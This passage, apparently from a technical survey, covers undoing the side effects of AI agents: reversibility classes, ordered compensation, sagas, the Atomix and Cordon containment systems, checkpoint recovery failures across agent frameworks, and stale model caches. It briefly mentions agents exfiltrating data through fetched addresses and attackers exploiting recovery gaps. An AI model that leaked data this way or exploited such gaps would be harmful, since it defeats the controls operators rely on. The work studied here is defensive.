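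A leaked password falls between these cases. Changing the password makes the leak harmless, although anyone who read the old one still knows it. The change discharges the effect if the owner's stated standard is that no outsider can log in. Waghmare and Sufi's rules are stricter because they do not allow an operator to lower the class of a disclosure.

Actions that look harmless can also disclose information. Fetching a web page seems like a read, but the requested address can carry private data to the site's owner. Once an agent has read any data, Waghmare and Sufi's session rule therefore assigns R4 to every call that could send data out, unless all the call's destinations are on an approved list. They are more lenient about incidental notifications. If an agent edits a document and its followers automatically receive a message, they class the edit by whether someone can restore the document.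 But if the followers are among the declared observers, a complete rollback must also account for the notification.

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They labelled 333 as having no effect. Of the other 203, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 31 exactly restorable. Even 31 may be too many, because Sufi later reviewed a sample that included all 31 and gave that label to only two of the sampled tools. Only 75 of the 148 completed ratings matched the original labels, partly because of different assumptions about who might observe a change and who could reverse it. Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed, so the review does not show which labels are right.

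A tool's name is not enough to determine its class. Waghmare and Sufi found that the documented way to undo a commit in Git, a system for tracking versions of code, normally restored everything they measured. But when the commit completed a merge, the same command restored the files and lost the markers of the pending merge. In their browser tests, reopening a closed tab recovered unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three browsers recovered unsaved text from a rich-text editor.

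### Consequences before causes

A rollback also has to undo things in the right order. Suppose a system applies effects $f_1, \ldots, f_n$ and passes through the states $\delta_0, \ldots, \delta_n$. Each effect has an inverse that works from the state the effect produced:

$$\delta_i = f_i(\delta_{i-1}), \qquad g_i(\delta_i) = \delta_{i-1}.$$

If the system undoes the last effect first, $g_n$ starts from $\delta_n$ and returns $\delta_{n-1}$, which is exactly the state that $g_{n-1}$ needs. Continuing in this way gives

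$$g_1(g_2(\cdots g_n(\delta_n)\cdots)) = \delta_0.$$

In any other order, an inverse may start from a state it wasn't designed for. In the cloud-key task, deleting the new key before changing the configuration back would cut off the reporting service, which would still be using that key.

Undoing actions in strict reverse order is sufficient but often unnecessary, since unrelated effects do not interfere with each other. In *A Theory of Reversibility for Erlang*, Lanese, Nishida and colleagues (2018) use a weaker rule called causal consistency, under which an action can be undone only after everything that depends on it has been undone. They developed it for a simplified version of Erlang, a programming language in which separate processes communicate by sending messages. If one process starts another, undoing that start requires first undoing everything the second process did. Their rollback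 operator automatically extends the rollback to dependent processes.

Zhai and colleagues' recovery procedure does not follow this rule. It finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the user's new request, then works forward from there, undoing or compensating for each action. This is safe only if the later actions do not depend on the earlier ones. Their optimality proof covers how far back to go but not the order of the steps.

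A rollback that spreads from one process to others can undo a lot of work. As Elnozahy and colleagues explain, if a process returns to a point before it sent a message, the receiver must return to a point before the message arrived. Otherwise the receiver would hold a message that nobody had sent. Any messages the receiver sent after that point also become invalid, and if each process saves checkpoints independently, the rollback can force all of them back to the beginning. Processes can prevent this "domino effect" by coordinating their checkpoints.

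An operator can order another agent in the same system to roll back, but cannot order a colleague or another company to do so. Once an outsider has acted on an effect, the operator can only preserve causal consistency by persuading the outsider to undo that action, leaving the original effect in place, or compensating for it. Forcing the original state back can destroy the outsider's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files that an agent had edited and someone else had then changed. The table shows the result of each of three recovery methods, which was the same for all four files.

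| Recovery method | Later change in a separate paragraph | Later change on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved file | Erased the later change | Erased the later change |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
| Merge the versions | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later change | Left the file alone |

Restoring the whole file returned it to its exact original contents, so a test that checked only those contents would have passed. Similarly, in a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had added, and the database then looked just as it had before the agent acted. A complete rollback therefore has to include its own side effects in $E$. If it erases a colleague's paragraph, that loss is residue unless the rollback restores the paragraph. These tests made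 changes one after another, so they do not show what happens if someone edits the file during the recovery.

### The cloud key, effect by effect

The owner of the cloud-key task has to declare a boundary before anyone can judge the rollback. Suppose the boundary includes the configuration file, the keys, every service that uses them and the team's inboxes. The observers are the operator and the team. The standard is that every service works with its previous permissions and everyone who received the email has received a correction. The table applies both sets of classes to the agent's four actions, assuming that the cloud provider cannot reactivate a revoked key.

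| Action | April 2026 class | November 2026 class | What the rollback can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the new key | Reversible | R3, because it changes credentials | Delete the key once nothing uses it |
| Edit the configuration | Reversible | R1 if a saved copy exists and no outsider has seen the change | Restore the old text, with a replacement key in place of the revoked one |
| Revoke the old key | Compensable | R3, because it changes credentials | Issue a replacement with the old permissions |
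| Email the team | Compensable | R4 if the team counts as outsiders | Send a correction |

The operator starts with the email, the last of the four actions, and asks the team to stop switching to the new key. One colleague has already moved a script to the new key, so deleting it now would break the script. The operator then issues a replacement for the old key and changes the reporting service's configuration to use the replacement. Restoring the old configuration file would not work because it names the revoked key, so the rollback has to compensate for the edit instead of reversing it. Once the colleague has also moved the script to the replacement key, the operator can delete the new key.

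The rollback has dealt with all four actions in the agent's log. However, the nightly backup also used the old key and failed after the agent revoked it. The backup is inside the declared boundary, so its failure counts as an effect of the revocation, but the failure does not appear in the agent's log. Coverage fails until the operator finds the error in the backup system's own records. A replacement key lets the next backup run, but it cannot recreate last night's version of files that have changed since. The missing backup is residue, so the rollback is not effect-complete.

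A stricter owner might also require that the team not know about the change, in which case the email would be residue too, whatever the correction said. Any one-time approvals the agent used for the revocation and the email stay used under either standard, and the operator needs separate authority to issue the replacement key.

Most of this residue exists because the agent revoked the old key and sent the email before anyone had checked the new key. If it had waited, the old key would still have worked, the backup would have run and no colleague would have switched keys. The operator could then have rolled back by restoring one file and deleting one key.

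## Holding effects back and compensating for them

An agent's software can automatically hold back irreversible effects until the rest of the task has succeeded. In the 1980s, database researchers worked out a general way to compensate for effects that have already happened, and recent agent systems combine the two methods.

### Sagas

A database transaction is a group of operations that the database either completes in full or undoes in full. To ensure this, the database usually locks everything the transaction touches until it ends. If it takes hours, everyone else who needs the same data has to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a task into shorter transactions $T_1, \ldots, T_n$, each of which makes its changes permanent as soon as it finishes. Each $T_i$ has a compensating transaction $C_i$. The database then guarantees that it will run either

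$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n$$

or, for some $j$ with $0 \le j < n$,

$$T_1, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_1.$$

Suppose a customer books seats on five flights and stops to think after each one. A single transaction would keep the first flight locked until the customer had finished all five bookings. In a saga, other people can book that flight as soon as the first booking is made, and if the fourth booking fails, the system cancels the third, the second and the first.

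A compensating step has to undo the saga's own change without erasing changes others have made since. If the saga's booking raises a flight's reservations from 40 to 41 and another customer's raises them to 42, restoring the old value of 40 would lose the other customer's booking. The compensating step has to subtract one instead, leaving 41. As *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* explains, compensation guarantees a consistent state, but not necessarily the one that would have existed without the original transaction. For example, someone who found the flight full may have already booked with another airline.

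That customer saw an intermediate state. Sagas allow this in exchange for shorter locks, and Garcia-Molina and Salem accept that one saga may read another's partial results. Compensation can also fail. arc42's *saga pattern*, a reference page for software architects, recommends retrying a failed compensation and bringing in a person if it keeps failing. It also warns that a step that seemed to time out may succeed late, so a charge may arrive after its refund, and that nobody can retract an email sent too early in the sequence.

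A database can undo an interrupted transaction from its log alone, but undoing a saga also requires the code for its compensating steps. Garcia-Molina and Salem therefore suggest storing the code for each compensating step $C_i$ in the database by the time $T_i$ becomes permanent. This is harder with an agent because the model chooses its calls as it goes, so nobody knows the sequence in advance.

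### How Atomix settles a transaction

In a saga every step takes effect at once. Atomix, the system that Mohammadi and colleagues built for agents, allows this only for effects it can compensate for. An Atomix transaction is a group of effects that should succeed or fail together, such as the bookings for one trip. For each tool, a developer writes an adapter that states which resources a call touches and how Atomix should treat its effect:

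- If the effect is reversible, such as a hotel reservation, the tool runs immediately and the adapter supplies a compensating call.
- If Atomix can store the change itself, as with a local file, it applies the change later.
- If the effect is irreversible, such as an email, Atomix holds the call and tells the agent that it is queued.

Each transaction then goes through four steps:

1. **Recording.** While the agent works, Atomix records every resource the transaction reads and every effect it has or may have.
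2. **Sealing.** Once no calls are still running, the orchestrator, the software that coordinates the agents, closes this list. If a tool later tries to add to it, Atomix aborts the transaction.
3. **Waiting.** The transaction waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive.
4. **Committing or aborting.** On a commit, Atomix releases the held effects and accepts the completed ones as final. On an abort, it discards the held effects and compensates for the completed ones.

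The order of transactions depends on numbers called epochs, which Atomix assigns from a counter. Let $R(T)$ be the resources on the sealed list of transaction $T$, and $e(T)$ the highest epoch on that list. Each resource $r$ has a cursor called its frontier. The transaction may commit only when

$$\text{frontier}(r) \ge e(T) \quad \text{for every } r \in R(T).$$

The orchestrator may raise $\text{frontier}(r)$ to $e$ only after every transaction that touches $r$ and has an epoch below $e$ has committed or aborted. Suppose the frontiers are 3 for a hotel, 5 for a flight and 4 for a rental car, and three sealed transactions are waiting:

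| Transaction | Epoch | Resources | Can it commit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Hotel | Yes, since 3 ≥ 3 |
| B | 5 | Hotel, flight | No, since the hotel's frontier is 3 |
| C | 4 | Car | Yes, since 4 ≥ 4 |

After A finishes, the orchestrator can raise the hotel's frontier to 5, and B then satisfies the rule. C never has to wait for either because it uses a different resource.

B may still have based its plan on old data, so Atomix also gives each resource a version number, which rises whenever a transaction commits a change to it. If B read the hotel's record at version 7 and A's commit raised the version to 8, Atomix aborts B and retries it with the new data. In a test with four agents changing the same orders, removing this check led to almost five conflicting changes per run, while the full system had none.

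These frontiers only put transactions in order. They are different from the effect frontier, which is the point after which nobody can prevent an effect. The email reaches its effect frontier after Atomix commits, but the hotel reservation passes its own while the transaction is still open.

The commit rule also depends on the orchestrator moving the cursors correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues made the orchestrator raise a frontier too early, all 200 test transactions committed out of order. When it never raised the frontier, none committed out of order, but all 200 waited indefinitely.

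### A trip that falls through

In Atomix's main example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel room and a rental car, then sends a confirmation email. The reservations run immediately, so the agent gets real confirmations from the providers, but Atomix holds the email. If everything succeeds, Atomix sends the email and treats the reservations as final. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the others in reverse order of dependency and discards the email, so the customer doesn't receive a confirmation for a cancelled trip.

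The hotel may still charge a cancellation fee, and while the reservation existed, it may have turned another guest away. Atomix reports an abort as clean only if every compensation succeeded. It uses three other labels for residue:

- **Leaked** means that an irreversible effect got out before the decision to abort.
- **Unresolved** covers failed or missing compensations and leftover costs such as the cancellation fee.
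- **Partial commit** means that Atomix released one of several irreversible effects and a later one then failed.

A partial commit can happen because Atomix has to release held effects one after another. If it sends an email and the payment provider then rejects a transfer, it cannot recall the email. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software above the tools can prevent this unless the outside services offer a way to commit together.

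The labels were accurate in tests where compensations were made to fail. With labelling switched off, Atomix reported 36 of 600 transactions as clean even though they had left residue. But the labels depend on what the adapters declare, so they would not reveal the undeclared deletion of a second draft.

Atomix also doesn't check whether an email or a booking makes sense. In one test, it committed all 22 invalid transactions, but it committed none when the developers added their own check before the commit.

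### Recovery under faults

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on retail tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4.1. Each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, such as the tool acting but its reply getting lost. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent finished the task and left no residue or duplicate effects. With Atomix, 57% of 30 runs were clean successes. The rate was 0 to 7% for six alternatives, including saga compensation, and 53% for checkpoint replay, which restores the workflow's saved state and runs the workflow again.

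The difference between 57% and 53% is a single run, so this test doesn't show that Atomix recovers better than checkpoint replay. Without faults, Atomix succeeded in six of ten runs, which suggests that the model's own mistakes caused many of the failures. The samples are small enough to produce odd results, such as Atomix scoring higher with a 10% fault rate (73%) than with no faults.

The results also depended on the pattern of faults. When faults came in bursts, at an average rate of about 12%, an agent with no protection succeeded in 60% of runs and one using Atomix in 67%. Mohammadi and colleagues chose the 30% rate as a stress test, and they compared Atomix with alternatives they wrote themselves rather than complete commercial products.

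An email test shows a clearer difference from checkpoint replay. In each trial, the agent prepared an email that should not be sent because a tool failed, the system chose another branch of the plan, the data was out of date, a check rejected the transaction, or time ran out. There were 100 trials for each of these five reasons.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
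| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly classified | 300 |

In a matching test with 500 valid emails, every method sent all of them, so the zeros do not come from blocking every email. Try-confirm-cancel, in which a service first makes a tentative change and then confirms or cancels it, did as well as Atomix but needed about 50 lines of code for the email tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Sagas did badly because they compensate for an effect only after it has happened, and checkpoint replay sometimes sent the email again when it retried.

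Atomix's result holds only if every call goes through an adapter and the developer has classified the email correctly, as the last row shows. In another test, an adapter that listed too few resources led to 66 conflicts in 200 trials, while listing too many only made transactions wait more.

### Checking the whole task before release

Atomix decides when effects may become final but leaves the developer to check their content. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines the combined effects of a task before releasing them. It puts file changes into a private copy of the workspace, where the agent can read them as if they were real, and holds messages and other outward actions in an "effect outbox". It also records which earlier results each new result used. The paper calls the whole collection a semantic transaction.

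Suppose an agent investigates an outage by reading logs that contain a secret key, summarizing them, and preparing a Slack message for the team. A system that checks each call separately could approve all three steps. Like FAVA, Cordon follows the data from the logs through the summary to the message, so it can block the message before anyone sees it.

Chen and colleagues ran 45 workflows, in each of which an unprotected agent carried out a harmful effect. Their versions of existing defences stopped 14 before the effect became final and detected five afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so this result does not predict how it would handle unfamiliar risks. Cordon did not noticeably reduce success on ordinary tasks. The agent scored 90.0% on τ-bench with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and 100% on Terminal-Bench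 in both cases.

File changes held in a private copy are also easy to discard. The table compares Cordon with Git commands in 15 trials in which an agent made a bad change.

| Method | Median time to roll back | Median file differences left | Agent could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

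Git's restore command left behind new files that Git was not tracking. Resetting and cleaning removed most of them, but did not restore a file's access permissions in one scenario. Cordon is fast partly because it does more of the work before anything goes wrong. Its median time for the bad step, the rollback and the check afterwards combined was 179 ms, longer than the 111 ms for reset and clean.

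Cordon guarantees rollback only for local changes it can control. It blocks unsupported tools or records that their effects lie outside its boundary. Once it has released a message, it can only help audit the message or compensate for its effects.

### Who chooses the compensation

Both systems still need someone to specify which operation cancels which. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses language models to help with this. It plans a task as a saga, in which each operation has a compensating one, and keeps a graph of how the operations depend on each other. In one example, a traffic alert disrupts a wedding guest's journey. The graph shows which parts of the journey and which later errands, such as a visit to the tailor, need to change, so the system can leave the rest alone.

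Chang and Geng write that after a failure the system returns to its original state. A saga can't guarantee this, since other people may have acted in the meantime. Recovery also depends on finding the right compensation, which a language model can get wrong.

In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) move recovery out of the model's plan. RAC intercepts and logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the problem looks temporary, then asks a language model for an alternative tool. If neither works, ordinary code uses the log to undo the completed calls in reverse order. RAC then updates the agent's context with an account of what happened, so the agent can continue from there.

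To find the compensating call, RAC looks for a pair such as "book flight" and "cancel flight" in the developer's settings or in a special annotation on the MCP tool. If neither contains a pair, RAC uses a language model to identify the call. The model may also have to work out which booking reference to pass to the cancellation tool, so recovery depends partly on the model unless developers supply this information.

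Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, with an ordinary agent built in the LangGraph framework, and with the same agent given recovery instructions. The table below shows successes in three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash on tasks that included failures the task description did not mention.

| Task | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs, with temporary breakdowns | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
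| Schedule jobs, with permanent breakdowns | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Book three flights, with the third always failing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

When a task could not be completed, a run counted as a success if the system cleaned up properly. With the stronger model GPT-5.4, RAC again succeeded in all the scheduling runs, but no system succeeded at the flight task. Three runs per task are too few to rank the systems reliably.

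The comparison also used a repaired version of SagaLLM. Perera and colleagues found that the published code failed and got no reply from its developers, so they filled in missing parts and fixed errors. The repaired version tended to replan when something unexpected happened. In one run without limits, it used five million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. On five planning tasks whose descriptions warned of possible failures, both systems usually succeeded, but SagaLLM used 52,000 to 250,000 tokens per task, compared with 9,000 to 33,000 for RAC.

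RAC has a serious gap for anyone who wants a complete rollback, because it treats a tool as having no side effects if it cannot find a compensation for it. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because raising an error would interrupt harmless operations such as printing a line of text. But a tool that sends email has no undo operation either, so RAC could report a successful rollback while the email remains in someone's inbox. Atomix's rule is safer because it reports a missing compensation as unresolved. In RAC's published algorithm, a failed compensation also ends the rollback with an error, which can leave earlier steps not undone.

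### What waiting costs

Atomix's processing takes only 7.7 microseconds per step, but a held email can't be sent until the whole transaction is ready. If one agent hangs, every later transaction on the same resource waits until the orchestrator gives up on that agent. Each resource has its own frontier, which keeps the delay from spreading to other resources. In a simulation of 64 agents working on different resources, a single shared lock made each task wait an average of 2.4 seconds, while Atomix's separate frontiers caused no waiting.

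Under Cordon, human review raised the average time for the 45 risky workflows from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when the reviewer approved every flagged action. The average fell to 23.6 seconds when the reviewer rejected them, because the agent stopped earlier.

A harder problem is that the agent has to continue after receiving only a placeholder reply that its email is queued. If the address is invalid, the agent won't get the error until after the transaction has committed. It may also tell the user that the email has been sent, and Atomix may then discard the email.

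Some tasks cannot work this way. Suppose an agent has to email a supplier for a price and then order at that price. If the email is held until the transaction commits, the supplier never receives it, and the transaction cannot finish without the reply. A developer would have to put the email in a separate transaction that commits first, so the agent could not withdraw it if the order fell through. This may be harmless for a price enquiry, but while smaller transactions generally reduce waiting, they also leave more effects already final when something goes wrong.

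Waiting also gives permissions time to change, so the software has to check them again when it releases a held effect.

### What outside services would have to offer

Much of this difficulty comes from services that expect a person to send a few deliberate requests. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, argue that agents will explore, retry and abandon work far more often, and list five features that services should provide:

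1. **Transaction identifiers.** Each request carries an identifier for its task, which the service passes on to any other services it uses. The service can then revert everything that belongs to the task.
2. **Tentative or compensable changes.** An airline could hold a seat until the agent confirms, or accept the booking and offer a cancellation.
3. **Conditional changes.** A service makes a change only if the data that the agent read is still current. GitHub's SHA condition for merges is an example.
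4. **Declared inverses.** Every operation states whether it is read-only, repeatable or reversible, and which operation reverses it. MCP's annotations provide only part of this.
5. **Cheap branches.** Each agent works on its own copy of the service's data, and a merge step reports conflicts.

Mraz and colleagues consider low-overhead branches the most important. If agents could try out a database change on a branch, they could abandon it without having to compensate for it. Merging the branches still requires care. In one example, an agent finds no uses of a piece of code and deletes it, while another agent sees the code and adds a use of it elsewhere. The two agents edit different files, so their changes merge without a textual conflict, but the merged program is broken. The merge step therefore has to check what each agent read as well as what it wrote.

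How long a service should keep a tentative change is an open question. An agent's task may last hours, but an airline loses money if abandoned tasks keep seats reserved. Automatic expiry frees the seats but may cancel a booking that a slow agent still needs. None of the five features can recall a delivered message.

### Paying for what remains

When recovery leaves a measurable loss, money can cover some of it. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes that the company running an agent deposit a bond before the agent acts. A contract states which actions and losses the bond covers, how to attempt recovery, what evidence counts and how to calculate the payment. The contract runs as a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, so the company can't refuse to pay a valid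 claim.

Recovery always comes first. Let $A$ be the loss that remains after it, $P$ the payment under the contract's formula and $B$ the available bond. The customer's uncompensated loss is

$$A - \min(A, P, B).$$

Suppose an agent deletes too many rows from a database and causes $3,000 of damage. Restoring a backup recovers $1,800, which leaves $A = 1{,}200$. If the contract caps payments at $1,000 and the bond is $10,000, the customer receives $1,000 and bears the other $200.

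In a simulated database test, the scheme reduced uncompensated harm by an average of 49.8% compared with permission checks and local recovery. In one set of runs, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Payments accounted for 1,198 units of this reduction, and the other 1,332 came from the scheme letting the agent carry out fewer harmful actions. An ordinary escrow service, in which one company holds the deposit, produced the same figures, so the blockchain changes who has to be trusted but does not affect how much loss the bond covers.

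The scheme also depends on someone checking the claims. In the simulation, losses rose about fivefold when nobody challenged inflated claims. At one set of assumed prices, settling a claim cost $278, more than a quarter of the $1,000 maximum payment. A bond large enough for ten claims runs out if one fault causes 16 at once.

A payment compensates for the effect only if the owner agreed in advance to accept money in place of the data. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude private data leaks, irreversible transfers and reputational damage from the scheme, because nobody can reliably recover such losses or cap them beforehand. They recommend a strict approval step before such actions.

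## What checkpoints restore and what they leave unchanged

Atomix and Cordon track the individual effects of a task. Restoring a checkpoint is simpler, because the software puts back a whole saved copy without working out what the agent did after the copy was made. How much this undoes depends on the recovery boundary, the set of states that the checkpoint restores. *Safe to Resume?* examined 12 agent systems with checkpoints and found three common boundaries: the framework's own records, the files in a workspace, and a whole machine.

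### Three recovery boundaries

LangGraph represents a task as a graph whose nodes perform operations such as calling a model or a tool. It saves a checkpoint after each "super-step", a round in which one or more nodes run. LangChain, which develops LangGraph, says in its *Checkpointers* documentation that a checkpoint holds the graph's state, such as the messages so far, and the nodes due to run next. When a user replays from a checkpoint, LangGraph skips the nodes before it and runs the later ones again, including their model calls and requests to outside services. Replaying does not undo any changes those nodes made to files the first time.

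Cline is a coding agent that works inside a programmer's editor. After each tool use, it saves a checkpoint of the project's files in a hidden Git repository, separate from the project's own. The user can restore the files to a checkpoint, delete the messages that came after it, or do both. Cline's documentation page *Checkpoints* says that the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero" and recommends checkpoints as a safety net for letting the agent edit files and run commands without approval. That is reasonable for file edits, but a command can also change a remote database, and restoring a checkpoint does not undo that change.

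E2B provides sandboxes, which are isolated virtual machines in the cloud. Its snapshots save a sandbox's files and memory, including running programs, but taking one drops active network connections. To roll back, the operator starts a new sandbox from the snapshot. E2B's *filesystem only snapshots* describes an option that saves only the files, so the new sandbox reboots without the programs that were running.

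The table shows how the three boundaries apply to the cloud-key task, in which the agent replaced a key, edited a configuration file and emailed the team. Its entries hold if the file is in Cline's project folder or E2B's sandbox and the operator restores a checkpoint taken before the task.

| State | LangGraph | Cline | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's record of the task | Restored | Restored if the user chooses | Restored if stored in the sandbox |
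| The configuration file | Not restored | Restored if the user chooses | Restored |
| Programs running beside the agent | Not restored | Not restored | Restored |
| Keys at the cloud provider | Not restored | Not restored | Not restored |
| The email | Not restored | Not restored | Not restored |

### What a restored agent starts from

*Safe to Resume?* describes the result of a rollback with a simple model. An agent system consists of components such as the conversation, the files and the running tools. Let $K$ be the components that the checkpoint covers and $s_i$ the saved state of component $i$. A component $j$ outside $K$ ends up in some other state $\rho_j$. This may be newer than the checkpoint, if the component kept running, or older, if it crashed and started again from scratch. The outside world $W$ is in whatever state it has reached by the time of the recovery, $t_r$. The agent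 therefore resumes from

$$\hat{X} = \big( (s_i)_{i \in K},\ (\rho_j)_{j \notin K},\ W^{t_r} \big).$$

These parts may come from three different times, so they may never have existed together. The paper's standard for a safe recovery is execution continuity. The facts that the agent carries across the rollback, such as "the tests passed" or "the user approved this", must fit together as they could have in a run without a rollback. A recovery can fail this standard even if it restores the checkpoint perfectly.

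### Five kinds of failure

Suppose an agent validates a deployment manifest, a file that describes how to install a program, and the framework records `validated=true`. The manifest is in a temporary folder outside the checkpoint. After a crash, the framework restores its record, but the system rebuilds the folder from an old template. The agent may then deploy a manifest that nobody has validated, because the checkpoint included the record but not the manifest it referred to. A checkpoint can also miss files of a kind it normally saves. Hermes, another agent that saves workspace files, leaves out any file larger than 10 MB.

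A checkpoint can also include all the relevant components but save them at different moments. An agent might patch a vulnerable file, test it and note that the tests passed. If recovery combines the conversation from after the tests with the files from before the patch, the agent may submit the vulnerable version. A consistent checkpoint that includes an event must also include the events that caused it, so a checkpoint with the note about passing tests must also contain the patch. Cline deliberately allows users to break this rule by restoring only the files. This is useful when a programmer wants to keep the discussion and try different code, but test results in the conversation no longer describe the restored files.

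Outside conditions can also change after a checkpoint is saved. Suppose an agent saves a list of current employees who may receive confidential documents, and one of them then leaves the company. If the agent later restores the outdated list, it could send that person more documents. Vague wording in the saved text makes such errors more likely. The study found 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on outside context, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". Saving the actual date or version number avoids some of these errors.

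Replaying the steps after a checkpoint may produce different results, since language models and tools do not always return the same output for the same input. In one example, an agent tests a program with a random sample of its test suite. The sample reveals a defect, but the agent crashes before saving the result. After the rollback, it draws another sample, which misses the defect, and releases the program. Repeated rollbacks give a defective program more chances to pass a random check. The agent may also choose a different plan during the replay, while an approval meant for the original plan still counts.

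Finally, a rollback can leave an agent with no record of an external effect. Suppose an agent asks a cloud provider for a new credential, intending to record its identifier and then revoke the old one. The provider creates credential $k_1$, but the agent fails before recording it. The agent returns to its checkpoint, requests a credential again and receives $k_2$. It then manages $k_2$, while $k_1$ stays active and untracked. For an effect-complete rollback, this is a failure of coverage, and the recovery itself can cause it. If the record of effects is inside the recovery boundary, restoring the checkpoint deletes every entry made since, so the record has to be kept outside that boundary.

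All of these can happen by accident, and the researchers also showed on real agent frameworks that an attacker can exploit such failures.

### How often recovery failed

To measure how common the failures are, the researchers took 347 task traces from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and AgentBench, and ran the tasks in five frameworks, 1,735 executions in all. In each execution, they restored a randomly selected checkpoint with the framework's own recovery function and looked for the five failures. To detect divergent replay, they reran the later steps three times. AI agents did most of the analysis. The researchers also labelled every case by hand and agreed with 98.7% of the failures the agents had reported.

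The table shows how many of each framework's 347 executions had each failure. CrewAI, like LangGraph, saves the framework's state.

| Framework | Missing state | Inconsistent state | Changed outside conditions | Divergent replay | Forgotten effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
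| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |
| Share of all executions | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

E2B had no missing or inconsistent state because it saves a sandbox's files and memory together. Hermes and Cline often had inconsistent state because they can restore files and conversation to different points. The frameworks saved checkpoints at different times, so the table does not rank them. For example, CrewAI shows no changed outside conditions because its checkpoints came at the start of a task, before the agent had relied on anything outside.

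For the 67.7% divergent replay figure, the study counted a replay as a failure if it changed an output that could affect the task's outcome. Some of the new outcomes may have been just as good, so the figure doesn't measure how often rollbacks did harm. It shows that an operator can't assume an agent will repeat its earlier steps.

The 2.3% figure for forgotten effects is low because most of the benchmark tasks involve local files, databases or simulated rooms. Few of them create lasting effects through outside services, so the agents had few such effects to forget. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the risk for agents that handle payments and messages.

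### Recording an action before or after doing it

The researchers therefore built a separate test of 96 workflows that did have lasting outside effects. Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice and record the payment. If it pays first and crashes before recording the payment, its checkpoint shows the payment as pending, so it pays again. If it records the payment first and crashes before paying, its checkpoint shows the invoice as paid, so the supplier never gets the money.

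Each workflow had one version for each order of the two steps. The researchers caused a fault between the steps, resumed from the latest checkpoint, and counted a failure if the agent repeated an action or skipped one that had not yet been carried out.

| Action | Workflows | Failures when acting first | Failures when recording first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
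| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 | 93 |

Because every fault occurred between the two steps, these figures measure the effects of a badly timed crash, not how often one happens.

If an agent crashes while making a payment, it can't reliably tell from its record alone whether the payment went through, whether it pays first or updates the record first. The payment happens at the bank and the record is in the agent's storage, so no single step changes both. If the agent pays first, a record of "pending" could mean that it crashed before the payment or just after it, so paying on restart may pay twice. If it updates the record first, "paid" could mean that the payment went through or that the agent crashed before making it, so trusting the record may mean the payment is never made.

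Even when checkpoints are saved promptly, an agent restored from one may not know whether it has already made a payment. LangGraph's strictest setting writes every checkpoint before the next step starts, but the payment happens during a step, before that step's checkpoint exists. The standard answer to the output commit problem is to save state before releasing output. This records that the agent intended to pay, but not whether it did. To find out, the agent needs help from the payment service, which could, for example, recognize a repeated request.

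### Aborted steps in a model's cache

A rollback can also miss part of the language model's state. For each token it reads, a model computes numbers called keys and values, which its attention mechanism uses to process later text. Software that runs the model often stores these in a KV cache so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole conversation at every step. If an application deletes a rejected step from the conversation but keeps using the same cache, the model still has access to the rejected text. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) investigated whether this changes what agents do.

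They define a correct rollback in two layers. Let $L^*$ be the conversation that should remain, $\kappa(L^*)$ the cache that the model would compute from it afresh, and $K'$ the cache after the rollback. The first layer requires the right state:

$$K' \equiv \kappa(L^*).$$

The second requires the right actions. Let $f(K,x)$ be the action that the model takes with cache $K$ and new input $x$, and let $X$ contain every input that can lead to a protected action, such as sending a document. Then

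$$f(K',x) = f(\kappa(L^*),x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

If a checkpoint restores the cache exactly, the model will take the same action on the same input if it runs without random sampling. But the same action doesn't prove that the cache was restored, because the model may still have the rejected text in its cache and ignore it.

In the main experiment, an agent had to send a confidential summary to the finance desk. A rejected step had named an unapproved recipient, in one of nine forms that varied in source and wording. Zhang and Yang tested seven open-weight models on all nine, for a total of 63 cases. They ran each case with the old cache and with one rebuilt from the remaining conversation, giving the model identical new text both times. The agent chose the unapproved recipient in 25 of the 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt one.

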